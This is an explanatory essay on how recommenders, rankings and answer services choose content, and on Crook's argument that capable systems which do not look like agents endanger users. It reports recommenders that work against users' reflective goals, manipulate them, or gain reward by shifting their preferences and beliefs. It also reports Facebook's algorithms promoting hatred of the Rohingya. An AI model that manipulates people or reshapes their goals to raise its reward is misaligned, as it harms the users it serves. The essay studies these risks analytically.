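# Risks to users from recommenders, rankings and answer services that do not look like agents

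## How recommenders, rankings and answer services choose what a user sees

A recommender system chooses items from a large catalogue to show people who did not ask for them by name, such as the next video on YouTube, post on X or track on Spotify. A ranking tool orders the results of a user's search. An answer service, usually a language model, replies to a question in prose. Few people scrolling a feed or reading search results feel that they are dealing with something that pursues aims. But the company that runs such a system, its operator, trains it on records of what huge numbers of people did and sets it to increase a measurable quantity, such as viewing time or sales. This quantity is the system's objective. Problems arise for users when the objective conflicts with their own aims.

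Without some kind of filter, the catalogues would be useless. The first stage of YouTube's recommender has to narrow down billions of videos, according to *Recommendation systems overview*, a Google training course for engineers. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, which YouTube published in 2021, Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender, compared YouTube without one to a massive library with no librarians. In 2008 the site had one "Trending" page, ranked by popularity, and not many people watched the videos on it. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that removing irrelevant options may also help people with limited time and attention choose in line with their own goals. They also take seriously the worry that recommenders steer behaviour towards the goals of third parties. A bad recommender is therefore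 fairly compared with a better one or a different way of filtering, rather than with an unsorted pile of videos.

### From billions of items to one screen

Operators keep most of their code private, but the general design of their recommenders is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remainder to perhaps 500 items that the user might care about. A ranking model scores and sorts these, and a last pass adjusts the order, for example to keep one author from filling the screen. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the result as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals", which may not be the ones most advantageous to the user.

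Most of the choosing happens in the two middle steps, which engineers usually describe as a two-stage system. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's system as one neural network that finds candidates and another that ranks them. The steps are separate largely because a good ranking model is too slow to run over hundreds of millions of items each time someone opens an app. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reason, which is that a ranker learns from items that have already passed an earlier filter, so it performs poorly on items far outside the user's interests.

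X's "For You" feed shows how the first stage can be so fast. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code, candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from everyone else. For the second group, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns every post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A larger model then ranks the remaining posts. If the cruder first stage drops a post, the larger model never sees it, even if that model would have scored it highly, and the user has no way to notice that it is missing.

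Some operators are now combining the stages into a single model. The Chinese video company Kuaishou replaced its pipeline with one model, OneRec, which costs 10.6% as much to run, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). Lipkina and Ulianova (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, report a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and the rankers behind them. The Yandex model learned how to order tracks from the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which was meant to pass on the preferences of the existing ranking system. Much of what the old system favoured therefore carried over, so the change matters less for users than it might seem.

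### How an objective becomes a score

The ranking stage gives each item a score and sorts the items by it. For a post, machine-learning models first predict the probability of each action the user might take, such as liking it, replying to it, sharing it or lingering on it. Engineers call such recorded behaviour engagement. The operator gives each action a weight, and the score is the sum of each probability times its weight.

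| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Post A ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, but post B ranks first when a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weight the operator gives replies has changed. If people on this platform mostly reply to posts that annoy them, the second setting produces a more annoying feed, even if everyone at the company saw replies as a sign of lively conversation.

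Weights can also be negative. Suppose post B has a 0.02 chance of making the user report it, and a report has a weight of minus ten. B's score drops from 0.34 to 0.14, and A ranks first again. X's system predicts fifteen actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which count against a post. The documentation gives the formula but not the values of the weights. Twitter, as X was then called, published its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called them the most important part of the release. He noted that Twitter kept them in a separate file, outside the code, because it adjusted them so often. It had already changed them once by the time he wrote.

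Thorburn and colleagues found no platform that optimises for engagement alone; operators also add penalties for things like low-quality news. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a simplified formula of this kind, with illustrative weights: a like adds 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, while probable clickbait subtracts 10. The prediction models are meant to be accurate, and the weights reflect somebody's judgement about what is worth having. More accurate predictions make the system better at getting whatever the weights reward, so if the weights suit the user badly, accuracy makes things worse.

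### When there is a query, and when there is only an answer

A ranking tool can use the same arithmetic as a recommender, but unlike a recommender, it responds to a request. The user can check the ranking against that request. Someone who searches for a cheap kettle, for example, can see that the first result is expensive. But the request does not determine the ranking's objective. In October 2012, YouTube began adjusting its search results to favour videos that keep people watching, so if two videos fit a query equally well, the one more likely to prolong the visit would come first.

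Users of an answer service are less able to check what was left out. The service writes a single reply from documents it has just retrieved, what its model learned in training, or both, and it chooses what to include and how to word it in the same step. Someone reading a paragraph about kettles cannot scroll down to the eleventh link, as they could with search results, and cannot see which kettles were omitted or that one brand was called "reliable" and another "popular". Recommenders and answer services are also being built in increasingly similar ways. *PLUM* (2025) describes a language model that YouTube adapted to find candidate videos. The model generates video identifiers much as a chatbot generates words, and the paper lists generating identifiers and ordinary language together as future work.

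### The next click and the long run

The scores in the table concern one showing of one post. Operators often care about results over longer periods, and reinforcement learning is the standard way to train for them. In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts to collect more total reward over a series of actions. Matveev and colleagues applied this to music, treating each recommended track as an action. The reward is 1 if the listener likes the track, plus a tenth of the fraction they played, and each later reward has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it.

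Suppose one track would bring a reward of 0.5, after which the listener leaves, and another would bring 0.3 and lead to three more tracks at 0.3 each. A system that optimises only for the next response picks the first. A system trained on the whole series picks the second, which is worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + 0.219, or about 1.03, if each successive reward is discounted by a further 10%. This can be good for the listener, since it stops the system from choosing a track that gets an easy click but leads to a dull evening. Training on the series also rewards anything that makes the listener's later responses more favourable, which could include changing what the listener wants.

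Matveev and colleagues tested their method on logged data and simulated responses, but YouTube has deployed a system of this kind. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing a hand-built weighted-sum formula with a small model trained by reinforcement learning to increase long-term user satisfaction. The model also accounts for what happens after a user ignores a list of recommendations, because that user may come back through another page. In live tests, the first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's satisfaction measure, and a refinement added 0.66%. An earlier YouTube system had similar gains, under one percent of watch time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

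Those numbers are small, though each comes from a comparison with a system that engineers had already tuned hard. They are also averages on a measure the operator chose, so they don't show whether some users ended up worse off. A system described as using reinforcement learning also doesn't necessarily plan for later rewards. Matveev and colleagues argue that, in practice, OneRec's version trains the model to agree with a ranker instead.

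### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

The best-known change of objective took place at YouTube. In early 2011, when Goodrow became responsible for search and recommendations, the team used machine learning to maximise clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that views rose sharply. But people looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then click on another video, and another. The system counted each click as a success.

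On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead. Daily views fell by about 20%, but just as many people kept visiting and they spent more time watching. YouTube told its video makers that year that the system would now favour videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". YouTube was therefore already trying to increase long-run viewing years before the reinforcement-learning papers.

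Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two accounts of why YouTube began to favour viewing time over clicks, and note that both can be true. One is that the change helped viewers, because clicks rewarded misleading titles and time was a better sign that people had found something worth watching. The other is that it raised advertising revenue, because more viewing time meant more ads. YouTube itself gave both reasons in 2012, citing happier viewers and more revenue for its partners. It also wanted to grow. Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that YouTube's leaders set a target that autumn of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

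The viewer's account explains well why YouTube had to stop relying on clicks, but it explains less well why watch time was the right replacement, because people can also spend time on videos they don't value. YouTube came to accept this. Goodrow wrote in 2021 of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman said that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube measures satisfaction partly through surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. Only ratings of four or five stars count as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't respond. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its system's two goals, along with helping viewers find videos they want to watch.

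Ratings are a better measure than clicks, but they are still a proxy. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that relying on ratings means assuming audiences will mark down extremist videos, but the people who watch those videos tend to like them.

### Who is involved, and three ways it goes wrong

At least four parties have a stake in the order of a list. The user wants something good to watch, buy or know. The operator wants revenue and growth, and advertisers want attention. Sellers and creators want to be near the top, and they adapt to whatever the system rewards. Creators made the misleading thumbnails of 2011, for example, and one of them called Goodrow after the change to say he could no longer pay his mortgage. These interests overlap much of the time. Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months.

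When the interests of a system's operator and user differ, the system can come to work against the user. One way is that the operator may intend it, as when a shop ranks its own products above better ones from other sellers. An audit by Dash and colleagues (2021), cited by Gamba and colleagues, found that Amazon's recommenders favoured the company's own brands over comparable products. An audit of results cannot by itself prove that Amazon intended this, but the company has a clear motive because it both runs the shop and sells in it.

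Or the objective may simply fit the user badly. In 2011, for example, YouTube's system did exactly what its engineers had asked, yet it frustrated viewers, which nobody at the company wanted. An operator can move from this kind of mistake to deliberate harm without changing the code, by learning that the measure serves users poorly and keeping it because it is profitable.

The remaining possibility is that training produces a harmful strategy that nobody chose. For instance, a system might increase long-run viewing by shifting people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to keep supplying. No weight in the formula would refer to tastes, and an engineer could read the objective line by line without finding anything wrong. The harm in these last two cases does not depend on anyone intending it, so looking for someone to blame is a poor way to find out whether a system works against its users.

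## The argument that capable systems which do not look like agents are a distinct danger

A recommender can work against its users without anyone intending it. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook (2025) thinks the trouble comes from a poor fit between what the system does and how people respond to it. People know how to deal with tools, animals and other people, but a modern recommender is unlike any of these. It lacks most of the signs by which people recognize an agent, yet it has several of the abilities that make an agent hard to handle. Crook argues that this combination is a risk of its own because people are not on guard against a system that can work against them.

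### Eight dimensions of agency

Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers define agency in different ways. Crook collected the properties these fields associate with agency, without choosing between their definitions, and merged the ones that overlap, which left eight dimensions. A system can have each dimension to a greater or lesser extent, and its scores on all eight make up its "agential profile".

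Crook's example is a neural network that picks videos on a site like YouTube. Its operator trains it by reinforcement learning, with watch time as the reward.

| Dimension | What it means | The recommender's score | Crook's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular outcomes in varied circumstances | High | Training tailors every action to one measurable quantity |
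| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High | Training adjusts the whole network at once towards one objective |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high | It models complex preferences and finds long-run strategies, but it needs more data than an animal and cannot transfer its skill to other tasks |
| Flexibility | Fitting behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | It matches a huge, changing catalogue to each user, but cannot invent new kinds of action |
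| Autonomy | Starting actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate | It runs without supervision, but acts only when a user prompts it |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It can plan a series of recommendations, but has no memory that would give it a lasting identity |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low | Current recommenders have no machinery for this |
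| Embodiment | Having a body in a physical environment | Very low | It runs on hardware, but has no body to move or maintain |

The scores are rough, as Crook stresses, and they describe an idealised system. Many real recommenders are less coherent because they combine separately trained models with hand-set weights. Some are also more autonomous. Autoplay starts videos that users didn't request, and a phone that keeps sending suggestions looks a little like something with aims. Neither correction weakens the argument much, because it depends only on a system scoring much higher on some dimensions than on others.

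### Recognising an agent and dealing with one

Crook draws on research in developmental psychology and neuroscience which holds that the mind automatically sorts things into agents and non-agents as part of perception. The cues include a body (an animated one on a screen may be enough), movement that starts by itself, a visible tendency to bring about some result, and persistence as the same thing over time. People usually need some combination of these cues to see something as an agent, and a column of thumbnails provides very few of them.

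Crook calls coping with an agent "negotiating" its agency, which means continuing to achieve one's own goals while interacting with it. A runner who meets a growling stray dog, for example, may slow down or change route. The dog's body and movements make it both easy to notice and threatening. People are also hard to deal with because they learn quickly, adapt, and pursue their goals effectively, which an observer can't see at a glance. A recommender has many of these hidden abilities but few of the features that would make someone notice it.

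Goal-directedness complicates the argument because it matters both for recognizing an agent and for coping with one. Crook claims only that the two sets of features partly differ. But goal-directedness helps people recognize an agent only if they can perceive its goal. A viewer sees one evening's videos, while the pattern that would reveal the system's objective is spread across the viewing of millions of other people. A system can therefore be highly goal-directed and still give its users few clues.

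People who recognise an agent that might be working against them consider what they could lose, then avoid the agent, resist it or look for a compromise. When they don't recognise such an agent, they take no precautions and can form habits that serve none of their aims. Crook cites Bayer and colleagues, who attribute habits to "reduced self-surveillance over one's behaviour".

Part of the idea is older. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, had already modelled recommenders as agents whose rewards depend on what users do. In their model, the system gives each possible action *a* an expected utility:

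EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the user's current situation and *s′* is one that might follow, such as a click or a closed app. For each possible action, the system multiplies the probability of each result by its value to the system and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. The user also has a utility function. System and user cooperate where the two functions agree, and there is an element of competition to the degree that they differ. Burr and colleagues mention as background that people often interact with such systems without realising it, whereas Crook treats this as part of the cause of the danger.

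### When a system counts as an adversary

Crook calls system A adversarial to person B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. These are aims, typically about health, work or relationships, that a person chooses on reflection, reconsiders from time to time, and can reach only by coordinating actions over a long period. Crook needs such a notion because the main alternative, revealed preference theory, treats whatever people freely do as what they prefer, which implies that nobody could ever watch too much television.

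The words "as if" mean that the system doesn't have to represent anyone's goals and the operator doesn't have to wish anyone harm. Whether a system is adversarial also depends on the user, so a recommender that is harmless to someone with a free evening can be adversarial to someone with an exam in the morning.

Behaviour is contrary to a goal, roughly, if it makes the goal less likely than a reasonable alternative would have. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of passing an exam if she goes to bed at eleven, and a 60% chance if she watches videos until one. Compared with going to bed, watching is contrary to her goal. But if she would otherwise have spent those two hours on a different app, watching may not have reduced her chance of passing. Whether the behaviour is contrary to her goal therefore depends largely on which alternative counts as reasonable.

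Crook then gives four conditions. When all of them hold, a system's agential profile helps to explain a harm:

1. The user suffers harm as a result of behaving contrary to their higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system behaves as though it were maximising a measure whose value depends on the user behaving that way.
3. The harm depends on the agential properties the system does have, such as learning and flexibility. Without them it would not have happened, or would have been less severe.
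4. The harm depends on the user's failure to recognise the system as an agent. With recognition it would not have happened, or would have been less severe.

Condition 3 excludes simple machines that hurt people by breaking down. Condition 4 matters most to the argument, because the danger is distinct only if users fail to recognize what they are dealing with. If a system met the first three conditions but harmed users who knew exactly what it was, that would be a serious problem, but the system's unassuming appearance would have nothing to do with it.

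### The case of digital addiction

Crook applies the conditions to people who habitually overuse video sites and social media.

As evidence of harm, Crook cites research in which many users report spending more time than they would like on platforms that use AI to organise content, and a meta-analysis that links problematic internet use to worse mental health among students. The users' reports fit condition 1 well. The link with mental health is weaker evidence, because unhappy people may go online more.

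Crook infers condition 2 from the business model. Platforms funded by advertising need attention, so their systems behave as though they were maximising something close to time spent, even where the operator keeps the exact objective secret. Crook accepts that this makes a system adversarial only if heavy use conflicts with users' goals, and relies on condition 1 to show that it does. The inference is weaker where an operator also trains on viewers' ratings, as YouTube does, and the more heavily those ratings count, the weaker it is.

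On the role of agential properties, Crook cites Hasan and colleagues, who found that recommender use had "a significant positive influence on excessive usage of video websites", and Cao and colleagues, who found that personalisation strengthened people's attachment to social media and so led to addictive behaviour. Crook considers goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible explanation, and may well be right. But condition 3 is about what would have happened without those properties. Testing that would mean removing them and leaving the rest of the app unchanged, for instance by replacing the learned ranking with a fixed one.

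Crook concedes that condition 4 is the most contentious and calls the support for it "merely suggestive evidence". That support comes from experiments in which people responded differently to a system when researchers described it in different words. The experiments make it likely that perceptions of a system are easy to shift, but they don't show whether someone who perceives a system as an agent goes to bed any earlier.

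### Is watch time adversarial or only indifferent?

Watch time includes both wanted and unwanted viewing. Suppose a user wants to watch for 30 minutes but watches for 75. If the operator measures success in watch time, 60% of its success with this user comes from the 45 minutes the user did not want. The system gets the same reward from a user who wanted to watch for 75 minutes and did.

That fits the definition of an adversary only if "depend" is read loosely. In the loose sense, a measure depends on people acting against their goals if it would have been lower otherwise. Watch time qualifies, since the first user would have contributed 30 minutes instead of 75. The strict sense requires that acting against one's goals itself raise the measure, as in chess, where one player's loss is the other's win. Watch time does not qualify in this sense, because a regretted minute adds no more to it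 than a welcome one.

The loose reading would make a bakery its customers' adversary because it sells more when they break their diets, though hardly anyone would call it that. The strict reading covers almost nothing, since operators have no reason to train a recommender to seek out regret. Crook's discussion is closer to the loose reading, as it covers partial competition, including cases where one party hoards something in limited supply. A user's evening is limited in this way. For the first 30 minutes, the user's goal and the system's objective coincide, but after that each extra minute spent on the system is a minute lost from sleep or work. So it seems better to say that the system becomes adversarial to a particular person at a particular point in the evening than to call it adversarial outright.

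A recommender that maximises viewing time can harm users even if its objective takes no account of regret. Given a choice between a video that adds 10 minutes the user will be glad of and one that adds 12 minutes they will regret, it will pick the second every time. If tired people are the easiest to keep watching, training will tend to favour whatever keeps them watching. A longer time horizon can reverse the choice. If the regretted video reduces the next day's viewing by 5 minutes, it adds only 7 minutes overall, and the recommender will pick the other video. Ignoring regret is therefore most dangerous where users' regret does not hurt the operator, and only data from a particular platform can show whether it does.

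The recommender also differs from the bakery in what it can do, though not in its goal. The bakery shows everyone the same window, while the recommender changes what it shows each person and keeps showing whatever sold.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. One of Klenk's examples is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which may offer someone an extremist video because it is likely to achieve the feature's goal, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it. On this account, being "only indifferent" is no defence, because this indifference makes the influence manipulative whatever the designers intended.

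But the definition is broad, and Klenk admits that it is hard to keep it from covering too much. It includes parents who steer small children by whatever method works, which Klenk suspects is often permissible. A recommender could be manipulative in this sense and still help its users get to bed on time, so a manipulative system is not necessarily adversarial to its users.

Incentives offer a more precise test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats them separately from intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the system's reward during training. A recommender could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, for example, because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Such a system would be more than indifferent to its users, because changing them would itself increase its reward. Researchers can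 also look for such an incentive before deciding what is good for the user, which helps because that is hard to decide.

### Who decides what a user's goals are

Crook's definition leaves the decision to the user's own reflection, but someone still has to find out what the user decided. A person may say "30 minutes" because it sounds sensible, then spend another 45 minutes on a documentary they are glad to have seen. Viewing beyond the plan meets Crook's test only if it makes some goal less likely. The 60% figure is correct only if every minute past the plan did so.

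Asking people about their goals can also change those goals. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people spontaneously want and the wants they endorse on reflection, which are close to Crook's higher-order goals. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents starts wanting to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. A survey about screen time or a recommendation might affect people in the same way. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate the wants people endorse on reflection by relying on clicks and similar signals, but that they can also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are.

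A deeper problem arises if the system has shaped the goals used to judge whether it does harm. *Beyond possessive agency* (Mbioh, 2025) criticises British and European regulation for treating agency as something an individual simply possesses, when the recommenders of YouTube and TikTok blur the line between the user's agency and the platform's influence. After a year, the person who wanted 30 minutes might say that 75 is about right. The harm has then disappeared by the new goal, but by the old one it has become a habit that no longer bothers them. Crook reasonably expects people to re-evaluate their goals, but the definition offers no way to distinguish a change of mind from a change that the recommender produced.

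The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms let people switch between recommenders, and that they give minors a default one designed for long-term value. Adults would then choose for themselves, while someone else would judge what is valuable for a child. The report also recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. If researchers asked both groups about their goals at the start and at the end, they could see whether a change to the recommender had changed those goals, although the exempt group would still be using the older version.

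### Whether noticing helps

Crook's suggested remedy follows from condition 4. Clear cues that a system is partly an agent might make people more careful. If studies showed this effect, the law could require operators to display the cues. If noticing that a system is partly an agent does not help people, the remedy fails, and so does the case for a distinct danger.

Two imaginary cases in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* suggest that knowing about the influence may not help users much. Marianne believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotionally charged posts, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away more resentful. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly what they are for, but she begins to doubt whether she should go without children.

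Klenk uses these cases to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. They count less against Crook's claim, which is only that people do better with recognition than without it, other things being equal. Marianne might have been even angrier if she had known nothing. Crook could also answer that Marianne has a conscious theory about an algorithm, whereas the relevant kind of recognition is an automatic judgement, like seeing that a growling dog wants you to stay back. She could hold the theory for years without ever making that judgement. This would explain why her knowledge protects her so little, but it's an awkward defence, because a notice on a screen supplies the same conscious kind of knowledge.

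Experiments have addressed this question only indirectly. Alshakhsi, Al‐Thani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, taught 40 pupils at an international school in Qatar about persuasion techniques on social media, such as displaying how many people liked a post. Half devised their own ways to resist, and half received ready-made advice. Ten other pupils had no lessons. Four weeks after the first lesson, scores on a questionnaire about problematic use, which runs from 9 to 45, had fallen from 21.30 to 17.85 among the pupils who devised their own defences. Scores went from 20.20 to 18.00 among those who received advice, a change that was not statistically significant, and barely changed among those who had no lessons. With only 20 pupils receiving each kind of lesson, the study is too small to tell whether their effects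 differed. The lessons also covered persuasion in general, not a recommender with an objective.

*Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) is a much larger study, with 2,733 American high-school students. A message that presented self-control as a matter of autonomy and social justice made them more motivated to limit their social media use than a conventional message did, but more motivated students may still stay up using it.

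*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a registered trial that measures behaviour directly. It is designed to tell users of Douyin, a Chinese video app, that turning off personalised recommendations can help curb overuse, and to record who turns them off and how their usage time changes. Users who turn them off get a different system as well as a different view of it, so a fall in usage could support condition 3 as easily as condition 4. A cleaner test would leave the recommender unchanged, tell a random half of users what it optimises for, and compare how far users in each half exceed the usage time they had planned.

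Notices also carry risks. Klenk warns that if manipulation no longer counts as manipulation once the victim notices it, victims become responsible for noticing it, and governments will find it easier to educate the public than to regulate companies. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), Klenk adds that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. An operator would be manipulating users, for example, if it tested twenty wordings of a notice and kept the one after which people watched longest.

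### Objections and rival explanations

Other scholars worry that people see too much agency in AI, rather than too little. Crook replies that both mistakes occur, in different settings, because neither "tool" nor "agent" gives people reliable intuitions about these systems. That is fair, but it exposes a gap in condition 4. People become cautious when they think an agent may be working against them, and they can recognize an agent without suspecting this. A shopper knows that a friendly sales assistant is a person but may still forget that the assistant earns a commission. Similarly, an answer service that chats in the first person could make users less cautious by seeming more like an agent.

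Habits also have other explanations, including brain mechanisms, social pressures and app design. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, a literature review, found that 17 of 86 works dealt with addiction, and that several of those blamed unpredictable rewards built into features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. These features would work even on a feed that learned nothing about its users. The review also takes from this literature a comparison with slot machines, which poses a difficulty for Crook because many gamblers keep playing even though they know that the casino is after their money. Crook regards such explanations as complementary and does not claim that agential profiles suffice to explain addiction. However, condition 3 requires that the harm would have been milder without the learned recommendations, and the more harm scrolling and autoplay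 can produce by themselves, the less is left for the agential profile to explain.

Someone might also reject the list of eight dimensions. Crook expects any sensible list to reveal a similar split, which seems right because learning and flexibility are hard to see from outside whatever else the list includes. But goal-directedness, flexibility and learning are also much of what people mean when they call a system capable. If recognition turned out to make no difference, the remaining conditions would describe a capable system whose objective conflicts with its user's goals, and that description doesn't need the word "agency".

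## How risk analysis separates agency from capability

People who assess AI risks rely on the word "agency" but disagree about what it covers. This matters because a company or regulator that looks for danger mainly in agents will miss whatever its definition leaves out. Crook's example of a recommender that learns to increase watch time shows how far apart the definitions are, if we suppose that the viewer has turned autoplay off.

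### Four definitions and one recommender

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, takes the broadest view of what counts as an agent. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, he says AI researchers "have, for decades, viewed all systems as agents", though some are very simple. In the textbook, a rational agent chooses the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The recommender easily fits this definition because it perceives a viewing history, selects a list of videos, and uses watch time as its performance measure.

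On this view, looking like a column of thumbnails does not exempt a system from scrutiny. But a thermostat is an agent too, so the label does little to identify dangerous systems. Calling a system an agent can also draw attention away from the people who chose its objective. Scientific American reports that Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in the 2010s, a strategy they "decided to pursue entirely on their own". But Facebook had chosen the algorithms' objective, which was engagement.

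Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification* is how far a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it. The recommender has a lot of this, since the operator specifies watch time and leaves the choice of videos to training.
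- *Directness of impact* is how far a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. Nobody at the company checks each list before it appears, but no video plays until the viewer clicks. Whether that click counts as human intervention is debatable, and autoplay would remove it.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective. The recommender scores high.
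- *Long-term planning* is how far a system makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead. A recommender trained on whole series of videos does some of this, while one trained only to predict the next click does very little.

Two recommenders can therefore look identical to users but differ in agency. This difference worries Chan and colleagues because, according to work they cite, recommenders with long time horizons have an incentive to change users' preferences and beliefs. They note that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on its training, even a simple predictor may shift people's interests instead of getting better at predicting them, which Chan and colleagues count as an increase in agency. They also distinguish agency from autonomy, since a factory robot can run for a long time without an operator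 while only making the intended product.

Other researchers have adopted this list. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic products, uses it as a loose guide because no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted.

OpenAI's account gives more weight to what a system can accomplish. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, breaks "agenticness" into the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its adaptability, and its ability to work with little supervision. The recommender runs unsupervised and adapts to new videos and new viewers, but its environment is a single app. Its goal is hard, since no person could sort billions of videos for each viewer, but also narrow, since sorting videos is all the recommender can do.

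Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance and generality, but their components of agenticness partly overlap with both, because a system that achieves harder goals in more environments is also more capable. They also assume that the user gives the agent its goals, and they define "user-alignment" as the agent's tendency to follow those goals. Someone who opens a video app never gives the recommender a goal, so it has no instruction to follow or disobey.

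*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out a five-level scale based on how far a model controls the running of a program. At the lowest level, a "simple processor" produces an output and has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, a "router" chooses between paths that programmers wrote. Higher up, a model chooses which tools to use, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. The recommender belongs on the lowest level because it returns a ranking that ordinary code displays.

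Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as users cede control to a system. Their scale suits a company deciding how much freedom to give a language model. But a viewer cedes control over what to see next, and can cede much of it to a simple processor. Their definition of an agent, as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", might even include a recommender that their scale puts at the bottom.

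| Account | What it measures | The recommender described above | The same recommender, trained only to predict the next click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Whether a system acts on what it perceives to do well on a measure | A simple agent | A simpler agent |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and planning | Fairly agentic | Less agentic |
| Shavit and colleagues | Complex goals achieved in complex settings with little supervision | Mixed | Mixed |
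| Mitchell and colleagues | How far the model controls the program | Lowest level | Lowest level |

Russell and Chan's group focus most on what a system optimises, while Shavit's and Mitchell's groups focus more on how much it can do by itself. The two approaches lead to similar assessments of a chess program or an assistant that books flights. They lead to different assessments of a recommender because it optimises one quantity very hard through a single kind of action. Crook's agential profile reflects this difference by giving a recommender a high score for goal-directedness and a lower one for autonomy.

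### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that if danger comes from a system acting by itself, then one that only gives advice should be fairly safe. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about powerful AI, which he thought had neglected the difference between agents and tools such as Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument.

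Agents and tools both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and other actions that would score well. A driver who dislikes the route Google Maps suggests can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for Google Maps to "trick" the driver, because it had no quantity of its own to increase.

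This assumes that P is something the user wants, such as a short drive, and that the action is separate from the message describing it. Google Maps scores routes and draws a map, and the driver drives. But a recommender scores lists of videos, and showing a list is itself the action it scored. An operator could not make it safe by removing the step that carries out the action, because the recommender would then show nothing. An answer service has the same problem if its operator trains it on how people react to its answers.

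To be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, the recommender would have to display its calculation to the viewer, for example that one video will probably keep them in the app for another 40 minutes and that three others would keep them for 10. An operator that sells advertising has little reason to show this.

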